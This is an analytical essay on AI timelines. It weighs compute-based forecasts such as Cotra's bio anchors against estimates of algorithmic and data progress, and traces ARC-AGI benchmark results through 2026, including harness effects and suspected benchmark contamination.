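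The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a network that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that runs a company, and each example would then contain years of computation. In Cotra's estimates, making the horizon a thousand times as long multiplies the computation needed for training by about 300. She considered the horizon the greatest uncertainty in the forecast, and nobody had a good way to measure it.

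Her lifetime anchor is well above 10²⁴, the plain product. She thought low figures were implausible partly because human technology usually falls short of nature's designs, and partly because companies would probably have found out already if so little compute were enough.

For the second step, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's economy. Her combined estimate was a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She chose 2050 as her median.

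The assumed growth rates turned out to be much too low. They imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, while Genewein and colleagues put the recent rate at about tenfold. Most of the difference comes from algorithms, which have brought a threefold gain each year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold or so. In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast forward to about 2040. She had come to think that training with quick feedback might be enough, and that AI able to automate AI research would soon lead to the remaining capabilities.

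At the faster rate of algorithmic progress, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to one of about 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor, so the lowest of her six possibilities now looks wrong, as she expected. The short-horizon anchor is a thousand times higher than 10²⁹ FLOP. At tenfold growth a year, the largest runs would reach it around 2028, although spending and algorithms may not sustain that rate.

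In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with recognising the importance of scaling and predicting the AI boom. That is a considerable achievement for a report written in 2020, but a forecast can be right about what will drive progress and still give an inaccurate date.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole method. He argued that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but he thought they could infer almost nothing about the date from it because they don't know the other two.

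Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because machines use energy so differently from brains. He thought machines would use computation just as differently, so the amount a brain uses was no better a guide to when AI would arrive. He also expected researchers to keep looking for methods that need less computation. Byrnes quotes him as saying he wouldn't be surprised if human-level AI eventually ran on a home computer from 1995.

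Yudkowsky's most concrete argument was against assuming that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a task needs. If they halve it every two to three years, someone in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, which appeared about ten years later, with only 8 to 16 times as much compute. Yudkowsky found this absurd. In 2006 researchers could not reliably train networks with a dozen layers, and extra compute did little to improve the networks they could train. In 2007 an entry that led the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody knew how to get the same benefit from one big model.

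Cotra's defenders can answer that she never claimed AI would have to work like a brain. Her method gives a rough upper limit on the arrival date. If training a very large network would work, and people can afford it by some date, then a cleverer method can only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew the large network would work at all. He also conceded that it was partly fair to complain that he had called the forecast both uninformative and predictably too late. He settled on saying that the forecast was barely informative, and that he separately expected AI to come sooner.

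The comparison with energy is less convincing than the argument about old algorithms. Within a family of neural networks, developers can predict the loss quite accurately from the compute they use, but nothing similar is true of watts in general. While that family remains the leading method, it makes sense to forecast compute. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size Cotra had in mind, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Later models have far surpassed that level, but they also used new kinds of training, so their success does not settle whether he was wrong about size alone.

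His main point, that the computation a mind needs falls as people learn more, still holds. Because that amount isn't a fixed target for hardware to reach, the brain's processing rate is a poor basis for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. His point is also compatible with the view that human-level AI needs a new idea but can run on conventional processors.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

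Bostrom's hardware forecasts were good. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the low figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005. He expected them to reach the high figure of 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Summit passed it in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku reached 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Bostrom also allowed up to ten more years for machines capable of the low figure to reach people working on general AI. By 2017 they could buy a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second for roughly $10,000.

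Some hardware forecasts were less accurate. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would do 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. The RTX 4090 graphics card alone cost more than $1,000 and was about 240 times slower than he predicted, or about 20 times slower counting its fastest low-precision arithmetic.

Forecasts of AI itself were less accurate. In 1988 Moravec expected the best supercomputers to match human intelligence by about 2010. His estimate of the brain's computing power at the time was only 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but without human-level AI. In 1997 Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning principles well enough to copy them. In 2008 he reported no major breakthrough in general AI and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

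People who think hardware sets the pace can reasonably reply that deep learning took off at about the time researchers could afford this much computing power. Epoch AI notes that a lack of compute held back many successful methods for decades, including backpropagation. Bostrom wrote in his 1998 paper that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he looked to the brain for something better. The poor scaling was at least partly due to a shortage of compute rather than a flaw in the method.

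However, the timing fits only loosely. The two graphics chips behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition could together do about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or 3% of Moravec's figure for a brain. The researchers used that power for training, and running the finished network took much less. This weakens the argument that the chips matched the few per cent of a brain that recognising pictures might take. Estimates of the brain's needs also vary so widely that a boom at almost any time between 2005 and 2025 would have matched one of them.

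The record doesn't refute the old argument that software would follow cheap hardware within about two decades. If "cheap" means $10,000 for 10¹⁴ operations per second, the two decades began around 2017 and will end around 2037. If it means that a government could buy one supercomputer of that speed, the two decades began in 2005 and have already ended.

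## Whether progress has come from faster hardware or better ideas

Researchers gained cheaper compute and better methods at about the same time, so we cannot separate their effects by looking at when the deep-learning boom happened. A more direct approach is to fix a level of performance and measure how much compute it takes to reach it in different years. Compute is a count of operations, which faster chips don't change, so any fall in the compute required must come from better algorithms or better training data.

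### Same performance, less compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms had by 2026 cut the compute needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, by a factor of 700. A training run that took 700 days with 2019 methods would take one day on the same chips with 2026 methods. If progress was steady over those seven years, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.55 a year, halving roughly every nine months.

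Measured algorithmic progress has been slower in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, with 44 times less compute, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend heavily on the chosen performance target. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with a little extra compute, so the newer methods seem to have added little. The old method might need a practically unlimited amount to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to the newer methods.

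### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

The usual figure of about 3 times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that treats the size of the model and the amount of text separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants. To allow for progress, they treated a model from year Y as if it had more parameters and more text than it really had:

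N′ = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D′ = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates of progress. Each year, a laboratory can use e^g times fewer parameters and e^h times less text and still get the same loss. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for that loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. Across hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, this factor was about 3 a year, or about 22,000 over the period.

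This method falsely assumes that every laboratory is equally good in any given year. It also assumes that a small model gains as much from a year's progress as a large one, an assumption that matters a great deal.

Later studies have had difficulty comparing old and new models, which seldom take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. In their model, a system scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Models of similar ability can then be compared even if they never took the same test. Their main estimate of progress was sixfold a year, but other analyses of the same data gave tenfold and twentyfold.

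The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability after someone has first reached it. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train their models on the leader's output. The researcher took a series of scores on a combined index of tests, listed the models that had reached each score with less compute than any before, and fitted a line through each list. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

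The rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, and one critic argued that this spread made the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had caused the high result, but withdrew that objection after removing both lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, according to the post and its comments. Another problem is that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests. The method also counts only training compute, so it omits the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer.

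| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025, including later training | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |

MIRI's range includes 20, the researcher's overall expectation for the following year. The first two ranges come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In it, Anson Ho, who led the work behind both, gives his own best guess for all stages of training as 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, which he admits might change for trivial reasons.

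The numbers are poor, but algorithmic progress is unlikely to have been negligible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate of about 3 times a year from an entirely different method, which takes the fall in the price of open models and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. It also quotes Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year. These figures agree well with the older estimate, but they don't test the higher estimates.

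### What the improvements were

If training had become 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become almost a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the improvements by experiment. They mainly used ablation, which means removing one improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. They tested changes such as better ways of marking each word's position, keeping the numbers inside the network to a similar size, and adjusting the parameters. Most of these made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed.

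Multiplying the separate effects, including that of the change from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold gain. The changes together produced a 7.9-fold gain, presumably because some of them solve the same problem. Adding estimates from other research for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token brought the total to about 76-fold. The earlier estimate of 22,000-fold is 290 times as large.

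Most of the missing gain may appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, improvements to the transformer since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

The growing gap is what one would expect from two scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the loss above its minimum is a × C^(−p) for an LSTM trained with compute C, and b × T^(−q) for a transformer trained with compute T. When the two losses are equal:

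C/T = constant × T^(q/p − 1)

If q is larger than p, the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. With q/p = 4/3, for example, the transformer's advantage grows as the cube root of T, so a thousand times as much compute makes that advantage ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues also examined how laboratories divide compute between model size and text. A rule from 2020 put too much of any extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases parameters and text equally. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the cost of following the old one rises with scale. Extending all these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

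| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are again on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations, or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

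The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. As Ho notes, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the trend has to continue over more than a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute. Laboratories have also spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might reduce the gap. Still, the experiments make it much harder to believe that many independent discoveries produced the whole 22,000-fold gain.

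### Gains that need both

If an idea helps more on bigger machines, there is no neutral way to divide the credit between the two. Suppose a laboratory moves from an LSTM trained on 10¹⁶ FLOP to a transformer trained on 10¹⁹ FLOP. Suppose also that an LSTM needs 8 times as much compute to match a transformer at the smaller scale and 80 times as much at the larger one. The final transformer then performs as well as an LSTM trained on 80 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so effective compute has grown 80,000-fold.

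The extra hardware would have brought a 1,000-fold gain with the LSTM, and the transformer would have brought an 8-fold gain at the original scale. Together they bring an 80,000-fold gain, ten times the product of the separate gains. The credit each receives therefore depends on which is counted first. If the hardware is, it gets 1,000 and the transformer gets 80, but if the transformer is, it gets 8 and the hardware gets 10,000.

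The measured speed of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on compute as well as on new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The design stays the same from year to year, but each model gets more compute than the last. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but is always about twice that of ordinary transformers.

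This makes the growth in effective compute less dependable than it seems. The usual calculation assumes that algorithms would keep contributing a factor of 3 a year even if spending stopped growing. But if much of that factor comes from using the transformer at ever larger scales, it would shrink when compute stopped growing, even if researchers had as many ideas as before. On the other hand, Ho observes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain this improvement, so something else must have contributed.

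### Better data

Some of the progress may have come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's published model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public collection of text. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the results on ten sets of fairly easy questions. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or about 1.57 times per year, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

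Much of the improvement came from choosing text more carefully. GPT-2's original collection consisted of web pages from links that Reddit users had posted and upvoted. Newer collections start with far more of the web and use a trained program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

Model design did matter. Patel and Han think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible. As networks grow, their calculations can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and training can become very slow. Solving these problems may save little compute in a small experiment, but nobody could use a large cluster properly otherwise. Careful selection of training data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text, and people can sift the same web for better pages only so many times.

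Training data can also take compute to produce, which estimates of efficiency may leave out. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency excludes the compute already spent on the larger model.

Some newer methods depend on earlier progress in a similar way. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) accepts that real algorithmic breakthroughs contributed to the recent success of reinforcement learning, but thinks better data was important too. It helped produce pretrained models that succeeded often enough for the training to work. Someone who tried the same algorithm on a much weaker model might have concluded that it didn't work.

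### The compute behind the ideas

Researchers need compute to test ideas, but it is less clear how much they need. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations in pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total compute behind the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware they ran on. Four of them give an idea of the range:

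| Innovation | Total FLOP | Hardware speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which divides text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| The transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10¹³ |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compare tokens | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

The transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight graphics chips. One of today's leading chips, running at full speed, could repeat all of them in about eleven hours. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they do exactly the same mathematics more efficiently, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these, such as ZeRO, still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

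Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on each project's computing resources. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, and about half if each had been limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips. These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of such limits, because researchers with less compute would have designed smaller experiments and abandoned poor ones sooner.

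Barnett's figures may also be too low, because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that made an innovation possible, later tests at larger scale, and anything the leading laboratories kept secret. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most algorithmic innovations would not have happened if compute had never become cheaper. On this view, discoveries came from a great deal of trial and error, but published papers make them look like the result of clever reasoning.

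The compute needed to develop new ideas may also be growing. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, total compute rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar could buy rose about 1.3-fold. Researchers may need larger experiments because the easy discoveries are gone, or they may use whatever compute they have. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as training GPT-3.

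Finding an idea and measuring how good it is can take very different amounts of computing power. Barnett's figure for the transformer covers the original paper, but nobody could have measured at that scale the 352-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer in 2023. Small tests can also overstate an idea's value. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

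### How far researchers can replace chips

If compute and researchers both contribute to new ideas, having much more of one may or may not make up for a lack of the other. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute for research, and L is research labour, whether supplied by people or AI systems. The weight a sets the relative importance of compute, and r sets how easily either input can replace the other. If r is 1, the two inputs are interchangeable. If r is below zero, a fixed amount of one input caps the pace of progress, however much the other increases.

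Take a = 0.5, r = −0.2 and K = 1. The formula becomes:

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2))^(−5)

With L = 1, the pace is also 1. As L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32, so even an infinite supply of researchers could make progress only 32 times as fast.

| Research labour (L) | Pace of progress (Y) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 |
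| 1,000,000 | 23.6 |
| Unlimited | 32 |

Because the two weights are equal, unlimited compute with a fixed research staff would hit the same ceiling. The ceiling is very sensitive to r. It is about 6 when r is −0.4, close to one estimate for American manufacturing, but 1,024 when r is −0.1. There is no ceiling when r is zero or higher.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that estimates from other industries probably overstate how strictly compute limits AI research. The estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula behind them for increases of a thousandfold or more. They also cover the effect of adding workers but not of having better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be about six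 times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company, rather than the median.

Organisations can adapt, too. A factory with twice as many workers and the same machines may gain little at first, but over the years its managers can find ways to use the extra people. AI researchers with plenty of labour could plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, learn more from small models or look for improvements that need few experiments. Davidson thinks only one of these has to work. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and puts r most likely between −0.2 and 0. The argument about adaptation is good, but his judgement about the ceiling rests mostly on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers, so it provides little independent evidence.

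Davidson also argues that research depends on experiments, and that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which keep growing. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must therefore have fallen, but algorithmic progress did not slow down.

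Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken that answer. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at larger scales, that progress could have continued even while a shortage of large experiments slowed the search for new ideas. Davidson's claim that values of r between −0.2 and 0 differ little in the early stages also understates the difference. With 1,000 times the labour and equal weights, the pace is 10 times as fast if r is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if r is 0.

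Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well compute and researchers substitute for each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), measures how strongly they responded. A value above 1 means that r is positive and there is no ceiling.

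Using the raw amount of compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. They then allowed for experiments having to grow with the largest models, so that each one becomes more expensive even as operations get cheaper, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't permit a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

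Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Using a different constant fraction would not change the estimates, but both could be wrong if the true fraction changed much over time. The second estimate is also weak because it holds training compute fixed. This fixes research compute too, since it is assumed to be a constant fraction of training compute, so only the number of employees can vary.

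Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that in 2024 experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. This split is very different from one part research to three parts training, although the two figures may not count the same things. The estimate suggests that OpenAI thinks large amounts of experimental compute are worth buying, but it doesn't show how much progress OpenAI would lose with less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or at least asking managers what they could do with twice as much of either.

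### Is there one answer?

The share of progress due to ideas depends on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues' figures include algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, which accounts for 45% of the growth in effective compute. With the same growth in physical compute, the share falls to about 25% if algorithmic progress is 1.57 times a year, as in Patel and Han's experiment, and rises to 64% if it is 10 times a year, as Ho guesses. Even perfect measurements would not allow a clean division, because some gains need both better ideas and more physical compute.

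It makes more sense to ask what would have happened with only better hardware or only better ideas. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the loss of a typical notable transformer from 2023. The largest training runs have since used more than that. So if LSTMs keep improving at the measured rate, enough hardware could eventually have made up for never inventing the transformer, though at great expense. New ideas without more hardware seem less promising, because the total gain would have been less than 100-fold at the small amounts of compute used in the ablation experiments.

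This favours compute as the explanation for past improvements in pretraining, but it doesn't show whether more compute will be enough for human-level AI. Loss does not measure everything that matters, and nobody knows whether a giant LSTM would respond to later training as well as a transformer does. The same experiments also give some support to people waiting for a new idea, because one change of architecture accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Another change that large could save far more compute than years of small improvements. However, one example is little evidence of how often such changes come, and if the next one also shows its full value only at large scale, researchers may need a lot of compute to recognise it.

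## What the successes and failures of present systems show

If human-level AI needs a new idea, some ability should stay nearly flat while laboratories give their existing methods more compute. Every gap between models and people should shrink, though perhaps slowly in some cases, if compute is all that is missing. These predictions are hard to check because laboratories keep changing both their methods and their chips, so when a flat score rises, someone has to work out which change caused it. A flat score may also rise later, since, as Genewein and colleagues note, simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

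### Puzzles designed to resist scaling

The most useful long record comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Each puzzle in the original version has a few pairs of coloured grids, with one hidden rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to move shapes as if they were falling, or to delete all but the largest. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average.

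Chollet argued that a laboratory can get a high score on most tests by supplying enough knowledge or practice, so skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, and each has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should not help. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private.

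In 2020 the winner of the first contest solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on a harder version of the test, reports that by early 2024 developers had scaled up base LLMs (pretrained models that answer without reasoning first) more than 10,000-fold, but the best score had reached only about 34%. Even that score overstates what the LLMs could do, because most of the leading entries still used program search. Chollet reported that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far larger project, scored 5% in 2024.

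Under the GPT-3 scaling formula, using 10,000 times the compute lowers the loss by about 36%. Models were therefore getting much better at predicting text, but they hardly improved at Chollet's puzzles, as we would expect if an idea were missing.

### The step that turned out to be missing

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 test within its spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. o3 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

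The network still produces one token at a time on ordinary chips. But each step it writes becomes part of its input, so it can try a rule on the first pair of grids, find that the rule fails on the second pair, and try another. A base model has to start its answer immediately, with only a fixed amount of computation for each token.

By 2022, two years before o1 was released, researchers had found that LLMs often did better when a prompt led them to work step by step. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper traces o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, back through internal projects at the company to outside experiments with GPT-3. In 2022 step-by-step prompting looked like a handy trick, and it would have been hard to recognize as the start of the step that LLMs needed.

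People who favour scaling see reasoning as another way to use more compute. o3's results give them some support, since using 172 times the compute roughly halved its failures. Chollet's foundation sees reasoning as a departure from earlier systems. It credits reasoning with the first real signs of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in LLMs, and notes that the base models of March 2026 still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles.

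The foundation has the better case about the past, because a change of method closed the gap after more pretraining had failed to. But the same episode counts against expecting the next missing idea to delay progress for decades. A company committed to scaling made the change, which needed no new architecture or chip and went from a prompting trick to a product in about two years. In 2023 it was correct to say both that the puzzles needed a new idea and that LLMs would solve most of them within two years.

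### Harder puzzles and unexplained games

ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with puzzles chosen to expose gaps that "scaling up" does not close. The puzzles kept the earlier format, but their rules had more steps, and people needed about five minutes for each. LLMs without reasoning scored 0%, and by May the best reasoning models had reached about 3%. Entrants to that year's contest made progress with what *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) calls refinement loops, in which a program proposes an answer, checks it and revises it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

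ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to explore, guess the goal and plan.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level that an AI completes, it earns

S = (h/a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number that a fairly typical successful person took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a run at five times the human figure. Later levels count for more, and there is a cap on the credit for beating the person. A score of 0.5% therefore does not mean that a model won one game in 200. It may have completed a few early levels slowly.

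| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Program search | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best reasoning models | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
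| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

AI systems took about five years to beat the first version of the benchmark and little more than one to beat the second. On the third, the best score rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months. When the record was still 7.8%, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would master the games by the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

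The human standard is also lower than it sounds. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Remembering the last move

The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives a score of 99.9% for the same model with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context. With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the second harness, it keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, a summary replaces the older part, a process OpenAI calls "compaction".

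OpenAI had already tried these settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth.

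Memory handling is arguably a small missing step. It raised Astra's score by 37 points without changing any parameters, and extra reasoning could not make up for its absence. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings and reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score with the standard harness. Genewein and colleagues would call this kind of addition an evolution.

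It is a very small step, though, since OpenAI was already using both settings in its products. It was also not enough by itself, because GPT-5.6 Sol had both settings and reached only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on considerably harder private games. Most of that difference must come from the model. The memory also lasts only as long as the game, so Astra cannot use it to build up skills over a career.

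Which score is fairer depends on what the test is for. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but not tools built for the benchmark. That distinction seems sensible. In the foundation's own trials, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another, so the first result probably reflected the harness designers' intelligence more than the model's.

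Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman as saying that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

### Passing a test without the ability

A laboratory can prepare a model for a test with secret questions by using AI to generate millions of similar puzzles and training the model on them. The secret puzzles are then no longer very new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test, whether or not anyone intended it. During one official run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that the test's number codes stand for, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

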